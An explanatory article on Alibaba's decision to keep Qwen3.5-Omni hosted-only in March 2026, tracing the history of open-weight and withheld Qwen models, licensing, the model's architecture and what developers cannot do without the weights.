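# Why Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni

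## What did Alibaba release in March 2026, and what did it withhold?

Qwen3.5-Omni is an AI model that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, released on 30 March 2026. It is an omnimodal model, which means it takes in text, images, audio and video and answers in text or speech. Qwen is the name of both Alibaba's family of AI models and the team that builds them. Alibaba lets anyone download most of the family, and the two earlier generations of Omni were also free to download. But the company kept Qwen3.5-Omni on its own servers and let people use it only from there, and its motives for the change are not obvious.

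### Weights, hosting and open source

A model like Qwen is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model outputs for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights, a fairly short program to do the arithmetic and powerful enough computers can run the model without asking its maker.

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the first model of the Qwen3.5 series, gives a sense of the scale. Alibaba released it in February 2026. It has 397 billion parameters (the "397B" in its name), of which 17 billion (the "A17B") are active on each token. A token is the small unit of text, sound or image that a model processes, and a design in which only part of the model works on each token is called a mixture-of-experts. The programmer Simon Willison put the download at 807GB, or about two bytes per parameter, in *Qwen3.5* (2026).

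A model is open-weight if its developer publishes such files under a licence that lets other people use them. Alibaba released one in February, putting the files on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model weights. *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud's launch post, announces "the open-weight of the first model" in the series in its opening sentence.

The files of a hosted-only model stay on the owner's machines. A developer's program sends a request through an API (an interface for such requests), and the owner's servers run the model and return the answer. The owner charges the developer for this. The press also calls such models closed or proprietary.

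Many models are both hosted and open-weight. Although Willison described the February launch as two models, "one open weights, one proprietary", Qwen describes the proprietary one, Qwen3.5-Plus, as the hosted version of the open-weight one. Developers could therefore pay Alibaba to run Qwen3.5 or download it and run it elsewhere. Qwen3.5-Omni was available only as a paid service hosted by Alibaba.

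Journalists often call open-weight models "open source", but strictly, an open-source model requires more than weights. Open-source software comes with its source code, which programmers can read, change and rebuild. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and either the training data or a description of it good enough for someone else to rebuild the model. With the weights alone, other people can run the model and change its behaviour by training it further, but they cannot recreate it from scratch. Few companies publish everything the strict definition requires, and Alibaba does not. That definition matters little to the argument about Qwen3.5-Omni, because Alibaba withheld the weights themselves in March 2026.

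### The launch of 30 March

Alibaba announced the model in a company statement that listed three variants, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba unveils upgraded AI with video coding, voice cloning* (2026): Plus, Flash and Light. All three had a context window, the amount of material a model can consider at once, of up to 256,000 tokens. Plus is the most capable. Flash is smaller and faster, and Light is presumably smaller still, judging by its name and its place in the list.

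The model can transcribe speech in 113 languages and dialects, up from its predecessor's 19, and can speak in 36. It can imitate a voice from a recorded sample, tell a real interruption from background noise, search the web during a conversation and turn a video into something like a shooting script with timestamps. The Qwen team also reported that it could write working code from a video and spoken instructions without being specifically trained to, and in one demonstration it built a snake game that way. Alibaba compared it mostly with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a hosted-only model from Google, and The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video* reports the main results. On MMAU, a test of understanding audio, Plus scored 82.2 against Gemini's 81.1. On VoiceBench, a test of spoken dialogue, it scored 93.1 against 88.9, and on a test of understanding music 72.4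 against 59.6. Gemini was ahead on WorldSense, which asks questions about video with sound, by 65.5 to 62.8. These are Alibaba's own measurements. If they are roughly right, the model whose weights Alibaba withheld was about as good as Google's at listening and talking.

There were four ways to use Qwen3.5-Omni. The main one for developers was Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's service for selling access to hosted models. Its API documentation, *Qwen-Omni* (Alibaba Cloud, 2026), is dated 31 March, one day after the launch. The sample programs call a model named "qwen3.5-omni-plus" on servers in Singapore or Beijing, and each region requires its own access key. The developer sends a prompt, with or without a media file, and the answer streams back as text or as text and speech.

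A second API handles live conversation. The program keeps a connection open and sends sound and video frames as they arrive, and the model replies as the conversation goes on. Alibaba Cloud (2026) gave this service its own model name, "qwen3.5-omni-plus-realtime", and the server closes the connection after 120 minutes.

People who do not program could try the model in Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chat site, or in online demos on Hugging Face and ModelScope, a similar Chinese site that Alibaba runs.

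The documentation also shows how much the owner of a hosted model decides for its users. Alibaba advertised a model that could take in more than ten hours of audio, which is roughly what fits in the context window, but it chose to limit the API to three hours and 2GB per file. The API accepted video files up to an hour long, although the advertised figure was about 400 seconds of 720p footage at one frame per second. It presumably handled the longer files by sampling fewer frames or shrinking them. Alibaba Cloud also described the Omni models as accepting text plus one other kind of input per request (an image, a sound file or a video), which is narrower than the launch publicity suggests.

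According to The Decoder, which worked from Qwen's announcement, the team said the new conversational features were available through the real-time API. The Decoder listed Qwen Chat and Model Studio as the other ways to access the model. It also noted that, unlike Qwen3-Omni and the Qwen3.5 text models, Qwen3.5-Omni had no published weights, and that Alibaba had not named a licence.

Alibaba also announced no licence for Qwen3.5-Omni, which would have told people what they could do with the weights. It could have announced one in advance if it meant to publish the weights a little later. The predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, came under Apache 2.0, as *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family* noted when the model appeared. That licence allows commercial use, modification and redistribution without payment. The Decoder wrote in the week of the Qwen3.5-Omni launch that Alibaba had not published the weights "yet",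 when a delayed release was still a reasonable guess. Much later versions of Alibaba Cloud's documentation still present Qwen3.5-Omni as a model to call through the API.

### Reports of weights on Hugging Face

Some people reported that the weights were available. This was an understandable mistake, since one of the official demos was hosted on the site where developers download models.

In the mildest case, *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.5-Omni* (2026), a short blog summary from the day after the launch, lists "Qwen Chat, HuggingFace, and Alibaba Cloud API" as the ways to reach the model. The list is accurate, since there was a demo on Hugging Face, but a reader who knew the earlier Qwen releases would naturally take "HuggingFace" to mean that the weights could be downloaded.

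Other writers made the mistake explicitly. In *Qwen3.5-Omni Is Here*, on the blog of Apidog, which sells API testing tools, Innocent (2026) wrote that the model could run locally. The article recommended vLLM, a common program for running downloaded models, and put the memory needed for Plus at 40GB or more. Wanda's reworked version, *Qwen3.5-Omni Is Here*, on the programmers' site DEV Community, went further and listed Hugging Face as the place to get "model weights for local deployment".

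The demo contained no weights. Qwen's file list shows four files totaling 50.4 kilobytes: a 48.6-kilobyte program, a short readme, a settings file and a 21-byte list of required software. The Qwen3.5 download from February is about 16 million times larger. A demo of an open-weight model can also be this small if it fetches the weights from a separate page on the same site, but Alibaba had published no weights for Qwen3.5-Omni.

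Qwen named the demo "Qwen3.5-Omni-Offline-Demo", which probably added to the confusion, because most developers take "offline" to mean software that runs on their own machine without a connection. Alibaba's engineers distinguish live conversation from ordinary use, in which a person submits a file and waits for the answer, and "offline" was probably their word for the second. A later edition of Alibaba Cloud's documentation, *Qwen-Omni*, uses "non-realtime" and explains that this refers to ordinary request-based calls. At least one visitor had local use in mind, since the only discussion thread on Qwen's page for the demo is titled "About using this model locally".

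The demo is probably only part of the explanation. Innocent described Plus as a "30B MoE", a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, which is the size of the previous generation, Qwen3-Omni. Wanda credited the new model with the best results on 32 of 36 benchmarks, but according to The Decoder that figure also belongs to Qwen3-Omni. Alibaba claimed 215 for the new model. Both writers seem to have filled gaps in the announcement with the old model's specifications and, because they expected Qwen to release weights, assumed the new model could be downloaded as the old one could.

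### The technical report of April

In April the Qwen team published a long paper about the model, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). AI companies often issue such a report with a new model, and for an open-weight release it serves partly as a manual. This report was the second round of disclosure, and it gave outsiders a good deal of information about how Alibaba had built a model whose weights they could not download.

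The paper discloses a fair amount about the model's design and training. It describes a "Thinker" that takes in the input and writes text, and a "Talker" that turns the result into speech. It sets out the stages of training and some of the amounts of data used: more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material overall, about 4 trillion tokens in the main stage, and 40 million hours of recordings with matching text for the component that handles sound. It also gives theoretical response times for a single user, with Flash starting to speak 235 milliseconds after audio input and Plus after 435. Many pages of benchmark scores follow.

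The team covers availability in one sentence of the abstract, describing the model as "publicly accessible via API". A footnote links to the Model Studio documentation, and links to the online demos appear above the sentence. The team mentions neither a release of weights nor a licence, and gives no reason for their absence. Any customer can buy access, so "publicly accessible" is accurate, but it does not mean what "open" meant in the February announcement.

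The paper also gives no exact parameter count for any variant. Its abstract says that Qwen3.5-Omni "scales to hundreds of billions of parameters", and a note on response times mentions a "substantial scale difference" between Flash and Plus without giving numbers. In February, Alibaba had included the full parameter count in the model's name.

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus probably has around 400 billion parameters, though Alibaba has not confirmed this. The team started the language part of the model from the parameters of Qwen3.5, and it claims that Qwen3.5-Omni does as well on text and images as Qwen models of the same size that cannot process audio or produce speech. For that comparison it used an instruction-following version of Qwen3.5-Plus, the hosted form of the 397-billion-parameter model. The estimate fits "hundreds of billions" and rules out the 30 billion in Innocent's article. If so, part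 of what went into the new model was probably already public in an earlier state, and Alibaba withheld the result of the further training on sound and video.

The results in the paper are somewhat weaker than the claims made at the launch. CnTechPost had reported Alibaba's statement that the model's audio comprehension and conversation "comprehensively surpass" those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the team's tables, Gemini scores higher on one of the audio understanding tests, MMAR (83.7 to 80.0), and slightly higher on two of the dialogue tests. Gemini leads on more of the tests that combine video and sound, including a version of Video-MME that keeps the soundtrack (89.0 to 83.7). It also has a large lead on OmniGAIA, which measures how well a model uses tools to finish a task (68.9 to 57.2). The Qwen team concedes most of this in its summary, where it claims to surpass Gemini on audio but only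 to match it on audio-visual understanding.

The figure of 215 best results needs similar care. CnTechPost described these as top ratings in highly complex tasks such as audio-visual analysis and reasoning. The Decoder's breakdown is more modest: 156 of the 215 are translation tasks for particular languages and another 43 are speech recognition in particular languages. That leaves 16 benchmarks of a more general kind, and 8 of those also measure speech recognition. The model's real strength is speech in many languages, where its lead is sometimes enormous. On one test of Cantonese it got 1.95% of the words wrong and Gemini got 13.40% wrong. (The abstract says that the model speaks 10 languages, but the body of the paper lists 29 languages and 7 Chinese dialects, which agrees with the 36 given at the launch.)

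Light is missing from the paper. The team writes that the series "includes Plus and Flash variants" and tests only those two. Alibaba Cloud's later product guide, *Omni-modal overview*, likewise refers to "Qwen3.5-Omni Plus / Flash". Alibaba has not explained what became of Light. It would have been an obvious candidate for download, since most people can run a small model on their own equipment, and publishing it would have given away less than publishing Plus. Alibaba had already withheld the weights of its largest model in 2025, with the trillion-parameter text model Qwen3-Max, but with Qwen3.5-Omni it withheld those of the smaller variants too.

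## How open were Qwen models before Qwen3.5-Omni?

Alibaba had always withheld the weights of some Qwen models. In April 2023 it launched a trial version of the first Qwen product, a chatbot called Tongyi Qianwen, but did not let outsiders download the model behind it. Alibaba published its first weights that August. For the next two and a half years it released most Qwen models for download and sold access to the others, which were often the largest. The top Omni models had been more open than those in the rest of the family, because Alibaba had published the main model of both earlier Omni generations.

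The table lists the main releases up to February 2026. "Alibaba's own" means a licence that the company wrote, with more restrictions than Apache 2.0.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Weights published? | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | August 2023 | 7B | Yes | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen-VL | August 2023 | Built on Qwen-7B | Yes | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen-14B | September 2023 | 14B | Yes | Alibaba's own |
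| Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-72B | December 2023 | 1.8B and 72B | Yes | Alibaba's own (1.8B for research only) |
| Qwen1.5 | Early 2024 | 0.5B to 110B | Yes | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen-Max-0428 | Spring 2024 | Undisclosed, above 110B | No | None |
| Qwen2 | June 2024 | 0.5B to 72B | Yes | Apache 2.0, except 72B |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 0.5B to 72B | Yes | Apache 2.0, except 3B and 72B |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | September 2024 | 271B, 37B active | No | None |
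| Qwen2.5-Turbo | September 2024 | Undisclosed | No | None |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 3B, 7B and 72B | Yes | Apache 2.0 for 7B only |
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Undisclosed | No | None |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 32B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | March 2025 | 7B, also 3B | Yes | Apache 2.0 for 7B only |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 0.6B to 235B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen VLo | June 2025 | Undisclosed | No | None |
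| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Over 1 trillion | No | None |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | September 2025 | 235B, 22B active | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | September 2025 | 30B, 3B active | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | September 2025, updated December | Undisclosed | No | None |
| Qwen3.5 | From February 2026 | 0.8B to 397B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | February 2026 | Same model as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Yes, under that name | Apache 2.0 |

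### The published models and their licences

Alibaba's first downloadable models, released in August 2023, were small, and it withheld its larger ones. Qwen-7B came out early that month and Qwen-VL, which can also read images, on 25 August. Confino (2023), in *China leaps forward in the A.I. arms race*, noted that the largest version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, was about ten times their size. According to Confino, Alibaba said it also had larger models, which were not open source.

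A 14B model followed in September. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai et al., 2023) also described specialised models for programming and mathematics, but announced the release of only the general-purpose models, at 7B and 14B. The largest published model grew to 72B in December 2023 and 110B by the following spring. The largest Qwen2 model, released in June 2024, was again 72B. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) presented that release as part of the team's commitment to making its work accessible.

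Anyone could download these models, but some of their licences restricted use. Alibaba released the first generations under its own licence and began moving to Apache 2.0 with Qwen2, though it kept the 72B model under the older terms. Qwen's launch post for Qwen2.5 said that every published model in that generation was under Apache 2.0 except the 3B and the 72B.

Qwen2.5-VL, a set of image-reading models from January 2025, had two such exceptions. According to *Alibaba's Answer to DeepSeek*, developers could use the 72B model for free if they had fewer than 100 million monthly active users, and could use the 3B model only for non-commercial work. Very few companies have 100 million users, so the limit on the 72B model mattered mainly to Alibaba's largest rivals. The limit on the 3B model could keep even a two-person startup from using it commercially, and Qwen had said in September 2024 that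 users wanted models of that size for mobile apps.

Alibaba dropped these restrictions for Qwen3 in April 2025. The series had eight models, from 0.6B to 235B parameters, all released under Apache 2.0 according to the abstract of *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Qwen was probably more open then than at any other time, because Alibaba had published the weights of its flagship, the largest Qwen3 model it had announced. Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race* that the company said all its Qwen3 models were open source. That was true, in the loose sense of the term, until Alibaba added a hosted-only model to the series in September.

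Even the most permissively licensed Qwen models did not meet the strict definition of open source. OSAI Index's *QwQ-32B* grades the openness of the reasoning model of that name, which Alibaba published in March 2025. The model's weights and licence easily met the index's criteria, but Alibaba had not documented the training data and had published little training code.

### The models Alibaba kept on its own servers

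In spring 2024, after publishing Qwen1.5 in sizes up to 110B, Qwen announced "a larger model", Qwen-Max-0428, and offered it through an API. The name suggests a release on 28 April, but LLM Reference's *Qwen-Max*, a less reliable source, gives 11 May. Alibaba also put a demo of the model on Hugging Face without the weights, as it would do two years later with Qwen3.5-Omni. So even in 2024, a Qwen demo on that site did not mean that the model's weights were available there.

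Qwen-Max-0428, which Alibaba withheld, was only slightly better than the published 110B model. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of ten, Qwen-Max-0428 scored 8.96 and the 110B model scored 8.88. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for one, their ratings were 1186 and 1172. A 14-point lead means voters should prefer the stronger model about 52% of the time.

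Qwen-Max-0428 shows that Alibaba kept the weights of its Max line from the start, and that the line began at least eight months before January 2025, the start date given in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from much later in 2026.

In September 2024, Qwen described the launch of Qwen2.5 as possibly the largest open-source release in history. In the same announcement, it offered "our flagship language models: Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Turbo" through Alibaba Cloud's API. The Decoder described these two at the time as Alibaba's most powerful models.

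*Qwen3 Technical Report* revealed the size of Qwen2.5-Plus in May 2025, eight months later. It had 271 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as the largest published Qwen2.5 model, which had 72 billion. The report also gives reason to doubt that Plus was much better. It compares the "base" versions of the two models, from before the final training that turns them into assistants, on 15 benchmarks. The 72B model scored higher on nine, including general knowledge (86.06 to 85.02 on MMLU) and one of the programming tests (65.93 to 61.43 on EvalPlus), and Plus scored higher on the other six.

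Customers used the finished version of Plus, which may have compared better with the 72B model. Plus also needed about half as much arithmetic per token, an advantage these scores do not measure. As a mixture-of-experts model, it used 37 billion parameters on each token, while the 72B model used all 72 billion. In the abstract of its Qwen2.5 paper, reproduced on Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*, the team recommended Plus and Turbo for their cost-effectiveness. "Flagship" here may have referred to the product as much as to the quality of the model.

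Qwen2.5-Max, then Alibaba's best-performing model, came next, in January 2025. Qwen said it had trained the model on more than 20 trillion tokens, and offered it through the API and Qwen Chat but not for download. Alibaba Cloud openly called it "proprietary" and advertised its Chatbot Arena rankings of seventh overall and first in mathematics and coding.

Alibaba previewed Qwen VLo in Qwen Chat in June 2025 but did not publish its weights. The earlier Qwen-VL models take in images and answer in text, while VLo could also generate and edit images. The Decoder's *Alibaba's new GPT-4o competitor Qwen VLo is no longer open source* says it was unclear why Alibaba withheld the weights and whether the decision signalled a broader shift in its approach.

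Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its third-generation Max model, as it had with its other Max models, *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* notes. Alibaba first showed a preview, which The Decoder's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3-Max-Preview, its largest language model yet* says has more than one trillion parameters, over four times as many as the largest published Qwen3 model. The full version followed in September 2025, when Qwen (2025) explained how to call it through the API. According to *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, Qwen3-Max did not clearly beat the older open model Qwen3-235B-A22B. The preview scored higher than the open model in Alibaba's tests, but Qwen3-Max scored slightly lower on the Intelligence Index, a combined score compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

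By Alibaba's own measurements, its published models caught up with the withheld ones within months. Qwen3-235B-A22B, published seven months after Qwen2.5-Plus, beat it on all 15 benchmarks in the team's comparison, with fewer parameters. Five months after Qwen3-Max, Alibaba (2026) said that the published Qwen3.5-397B-A17B matched it at well under half the size. Alibaba never released the weights of the older withheld models in this period, but developers who preferred open models were usually one generation behind its best model and sometimes had one as good.

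### The two open Omni generations

Alibaba launched a main Omni model every six months: in March 2025, September 2025 and March 2026. It published the first two.

The first Omni model, Qwen2.5-Omni, had 7 billion parameters. The team built it largely from parts that were already public, according to *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025). They took the language model from Qwen2.5 and the image component from Qwen2.5-VL, and started the audio component from Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI had published. They then trained the combination on a further 1.2 trillion tokens of images, video and audio. The team also introduced the division into a Thinker and a Talker with this model.

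The weights of the 7B model were free to download under Apache 2.0, according to *Better Multimodal Performance With Open Weights*. Alibaba also sold API access to the model. It published a 3B version, but under its research licence, which rules out commercial use. Ding reported that the new model was efficient enough to run on phones and laptops.

Qwen3-Omni was larger and relied less on other companies' work. Its Thinker has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active on each token, and its Talker has 3 billion. With the components that handle images and sound, the full model has roughly 34.5 billion. The team replaced Whisper with its own sound component, trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, and published that too. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists three models under Apache 2.0: a general one, one that reasons at length before answering, and one that writes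 descriptions of sounds. Qwen put the commands for downloading them on the model's Hugging Face page.

The team reported that the older model had the best results of any open model on 32 of 36 audio and audio-visual benchmarks, and the best of any model, open or closed, on 22. In its article on Qwen3.5-Omni, The Decoder reported only the 32, as "top performance", which makes the older model sound stronger against closed competitors than it was.

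The same article wrongly dates Qwen3-Omni to April 2025. Hugging Face lists the technical report under 22 September 2025, and Willison described the model as one of several the Qwen team announced within 24 hours that month. The mistake probably arose because the Qwen3 text models came out in April. The wrong date makes the gap between the last open Omni model and the first closed one look like almost a year, when it was six months.

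### Qwen3-Omni-Flash

Some Omni models before Qwen3.5-Omni were hosted-only. In the September paper, the team also tested two "in-house developed variants" called Qwen3-Omni-Flash, one that reasons at length and one that does not. It designed them to be more efficient and perform better, and added support for various dialects. Neither is among the three models it released.

Withholding Flash made little difference at that point, because developers who downloaded Qwen3-Omni got nearly everything Flash offered apart from the dialects. The ordinary Flash model scored 77.6 on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, and 85.6 on VoiceBench, while its published counterpart scored 77.5 and 85.5. Flash did slightly worse at transcribing clean recordings of English, getting 1.27% of words wrong against 1.22%. The reasoning version of Flash had a somewhat larger lead on VoiceBench, 89.5 to 88.8.

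In December 2025 the team updated Flash, which widened the gap. Qwen (2025) reported gains over the earlier Flash of 3.2 points on VoiceBench, 9.3 on LiveCodeBench (a programming test) and 4.7 on MMMU, which asks university-level questions about images. The update was also meant to stop the model giving less intelligent answers in casual spoken conversation and to make its voice less robotic. Alibaba did not publish the updated model's weights. The announcement links to Hugging Face at the top but doesn't mention weights or a licence.

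Alibaba closed the Omni line in two steps. From December 2025 it improved a hosted Omni model but left the published one as it had been in September. In March 2026 it launched a new generation without publishing any of its weights. The December step attracted much less attention, presumably because it looked like a routine update and people could still download the main model of the current generation.

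### Was March 2026 a break?

Withholding the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni was a break for the Omni line, but not for Qwen as a whole. The summary of The Decoder's article says that Alibaba withheld them "in a departure from previous Qwen releases". This is false if it refers to all earlier Qwen models. The Decoder itself had reported on the hosted-only Plus and Turbo models in 2024, and on Qwen VLo and Qwen3-Max-Preview in 2025. The body of the article compares Qwen3.5-Omni only with Qwen3-Omni and the Qwen3.5 text models, and that comparison is accurate.

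The reaction to Qwen VLo is a reason to be cautious about inferring a change of policy from a single model. After The Decoder raised the possibility of a broader shift in June 2025, Alibaba published Qwen3-VL, Qwen3-Omni and the Qwen3.5 series. It also returned to publishing models that work on images. In December 2025 the team released the code and weights of Qwen-Image-Layered, which splits a picture into layers that people can edit separately. Apart from one more closed model, observers in March 2026 had about as much evidence of a general retreat from open weights as they had nine months earlier.

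Still, Qwen3.5-Omni did not fit the older pattern very well. When Alibaba withheld a model in an established line, it had normally published a smaller or very similar one from the same generation. Developers could download the 72B model in place of Qwen2.5-Max, and a near-equivalent in place of Qwen3-Omni-Flash. Alibaba published no such substitute for Qwen3.5-Omni in any size. Qwen VLo and Qwen3-TTS-Flash, a text-to-speech model that Willison noted was available only through the API, had also come without one, but neither was the successor to an open model that developers had already built on. Qwen3.5-Omni followed two open releases in the Omni line.

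Size doesn't explain the difference either. Only six weeks earlier, Alibaba had published the weights of a text model about as large as Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which, at probably around 400 billion parameters, was more than ten times the size of Qwen3-Omni. Alibaba had often withheld its largest models, but a size limit would still have allowed it to release at least the smaller Omni variants.

Developers also had specific reasons to expect the weights. In its February announcement, Alibaba said it expected to open-source more Qwen3.5 models "in the coming weeks", and the series then grew to eight published models. Alibaba had not promised to open-source an Omni model, but anyone who saw the name Qwen3.5-Omni that March could reasonably have assumed it was the next open model.

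In 2024, Qwen models labelled "Plus" could not be downloaded, but Qwen3.5-Plus was the hosted version of a model that anyone could download for free. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* reports that paying customers got a context window of a million tokens by default, while the downloaded model started at about a quarter of that and needed extending. They also got built-in tools that the model could call on its own. Qwen3.5-Flash was likewise a hosted version of a smaller downloadable model. (The article calls that model "Qwen3.5-53B-A3B", apparently a slip for the 35B-A3B that it lists in the same sentence.) Alibaba later gave the same two labels to Omni models that could not be downloaded.

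## What can developers not do without the weights?

Developers could read a detailed description of Qwen3.5-Omni and pay to use it through the API. That was enough for many purposes, such as building a voice assistant or checking one of Alibaba's benchmark scores. Other uses need the weights, and Alibaba's service offers a substitute for only some of those uses.

### How the model works

*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes the model as a chain of components. Two encoders convert sound and pictures into tokens for the Thinker, which writes the answer. The Talker then produces tokens that stand for speech, and a decoder turns these into sound.

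The software takes a recording with 16,000 samples a second and measures the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The audio encoder condenses 16 of these measurements into each token, so a token covers 160 milliseconds and a second of sound takes 6.25 tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that describes a slice of sound, not a word. The team trained the encoder on transcripts generated by another Qwen model, Qwen3-ASR.

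The vision encoder comes from Qwen3.5 and handles both still images and video frames. The system inserts the time in seconds as ordinary text before each piece of video. Qwen3-Omni instead inferred the time from the numbering of the tokens, but the team found that these numbers became large and widely spaced in long videos, which made distant events harder to relate. Writing out the time uses a few more tokens but avoids this problem.

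The Thinker is almost certainly the largest component. Like an ordinary chatbot, it predicts its answer one text token at a time. Some of its layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes more memory and time as the conversation grows. Others use Gated Delta Net, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. The team took this combination of layers from Qwen3.5 and reports that it is particularly useful for long recordings.

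The Talker receives both the Thinker's text and its internal representation of the conversation, so it can fit the tone and loudness of the speech to what the user said. A separate prompt describes the voice and can include a recorded sample, which the model uses to imitate a particular person.

The Talker produces speech in frames of about 80 milliseconds, judging by the team's timings. Each frame has several tokens. One gives a rough version of the sound, and the others, which a small extra module predicts, correct the remaining errors. The decoder converts each frame into sound without waiting for the next one, so the user hears the start of an answer while the model is still generating the rest. With a single user, Plus needs less than a fifth of a second to generate a second of speech.

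Text and speech must stay synchronized, although their tokens come at different rates. A four-digit number can take a long time to say, and some languages need more text tokens than others for the same sentence. According to The Decoder, Qwen3-Omni used a rigid one-to-one mapping between text and audio tokens. Mismatched rates can make a model skip words, mispronounce them or garble numbers.

For Qwen3.5-Omni the team put text and speech tokens into one sequence and introduced a rule called ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment). Suppose that a complete item, such as a spoken sentence, has *T* text tokens and *S* speech tokens. If *t* text tokens and *s* speech tokens have appeared so far, then at every point in the sequence

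*s / t* ≤ *S / T*

For a sentence with 10 text tokens and 40 speech tokens, the limit is 4 speech tokens per text token, so there can be at most 12 speech tokens after 3 text tokens. The rule lets text run ahead of speech, so all 10 text tokens could come first. The Talker can therefore read the words after a long number before it finishes saying the number. Nobody knows *S* and *T* until the item is complete, so the team presumably arranged its training examples to obey the rule and let the Talker learn the pattern from them.

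### How it compares with Qwen3-Omni

Qwen3-Omni, from September 2025, was still the best Omni model that developers could download. Most of the figures below come from the two technical reports. The figure for the older model's context window comes from The Decoder.

| | Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 30B parameters, 3B active | Undisclosed |
| Talker | 3B parameters, 0.3B active | Undisclosed |
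| Training of the audio encoder | 20 million hours | 40 million hours |
| Audio tokens per second of input | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Context window | 32,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
| Longest recording | About 40 minutes | Over 10 hours |
| Speech recognised | 19 languages | 74 languages and 39 Chinese dialects |
| Speech produced | 10 languages | 29 languages and 7 Chinese dialects |

Qwen3.5-Omni recognises 74 languages, roughly four times the 19 that *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* lists for the older model, and it also recognises 39 dialects. The increase in languages looks almost sevenfold in The Decoder's account, which credited the older model with only 11 languages plus eight Chinese dialects. However, Cantonese is the only one of the 19 that anyone might class as a Chinese dialect, and the new model's 74 languages also include it.

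The recording lengths given for both models are consistent with their token rates and context windows. At 6.25 tokens a second, an hour of audio takes 22,500 tokens and ten hours take 225,000, which fits in a context window of 256,000. At the older model's rate of 12.5 tokens a second, ten hours would take 450,000 tokens and would not fit. The older model's 40 minutes take 30,000 tokens, just under its limit of 32,000.

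API customers could not use the whole window for input, however. Alibaba Cloud's *Model list*, dated 1 April 2026, gives the exact window as 262,144 tokens and the maximum input as 196,608, enough for about 8.7 hours of audio. The remaining 65,536 tokens are for the answer. Someone with the weights could have divided the window differently, but in practice the limit of three hours per file mattered more than the cap on input.

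### What the technical report is enough for

A laboratory can copy the design. ARIA can be described in one sentence, and the paper also gives the order of training. The team first trained the encoders while keeping the language model fixed, then trained everything together, and finally moved to much longer recordings. The paper also describes a remedy for voice models' tendency to answer spoken questions less well than written ones. The team had the model answer the written version of a question, then trained it to give the same answer to the spoken version.

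A laboratory could also download several of the starting components, including the Qwen3.5 language model with its vision encoder and the older audio encoder from Qwen3-Omni. Getting the data would be much harder. The team used 1.99 trillion audio tokens in the main training stage, which would be about 88 million hours of sound at 6.25 tokens a second. Very few organisations have that much, and *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives no way to obtain it.

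Outsiders can compare scores without the weights. They can use the figures in the paper, or pay for API access and run the same tests themselves.

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored slightly lower than the instruction-following Qwen3.5-Plus on two text tests. It scored 85.9 to the other model's 86.8 on MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge, and 83.9 to 85.9 on GPQA, which has difficult science questions. Developers who needed only text and images could therefore download Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and lose very little. Those who needed sound could add one program that transcribes speech and another that reads answers aloud, but a transcript leaves out music, background noise and the speaker's tone of voice, all of which Qwen3.5-Omni could use.

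### Private data, further training and fixed versions

A developer with the weights can run a model on a computer without an internet connection. A hospital could run Qwen3-Omni this way to summarise consultations without sending recordings to anyone. With Qwen3.5-Omni, the hospital would have to send the recording to Alibaba with each request.

Developers who use the API instead have a limited choice of where their data is stored and processed. Alibaba listed the new Omni models for its international and mainland Chinese services. The international service stores data in Singapore but can run the model anywhere outside mainland China. The mainland service keeps both storage and computing in mainland China. Alibaba also had services that kept both within the EU or the United States, but it listed only other Qwen models for these, not Qwen3.5-Omni. If the hospital had to keep recordings inside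 the EU, the API would not have met that requirement, even if the hospital trusted Alibaba.

Developers also use weights for further training, usually called fine-tuning. A call centre might train a speech model on its own recordings to recognise product names and regional accents. On its page for *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B*, Unsloth, a company that makes software for training and compressing open models, advertises free notebooks for fine-tuning any published Qwen3.5 model.

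Alibaba sells fine-tuning as a hosted service. Alibaba Cloud's *Model tuning* lists three methods, which train a model on example answers, more raw material, or pairs of answers with the better one marked. Alibaba Cloud's *Introduction to model fine-tuning* adds reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its answers, but that document covers only the Beijing region. Customers in Singapore can start a training run through an API, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Fine-tune Qwen*.

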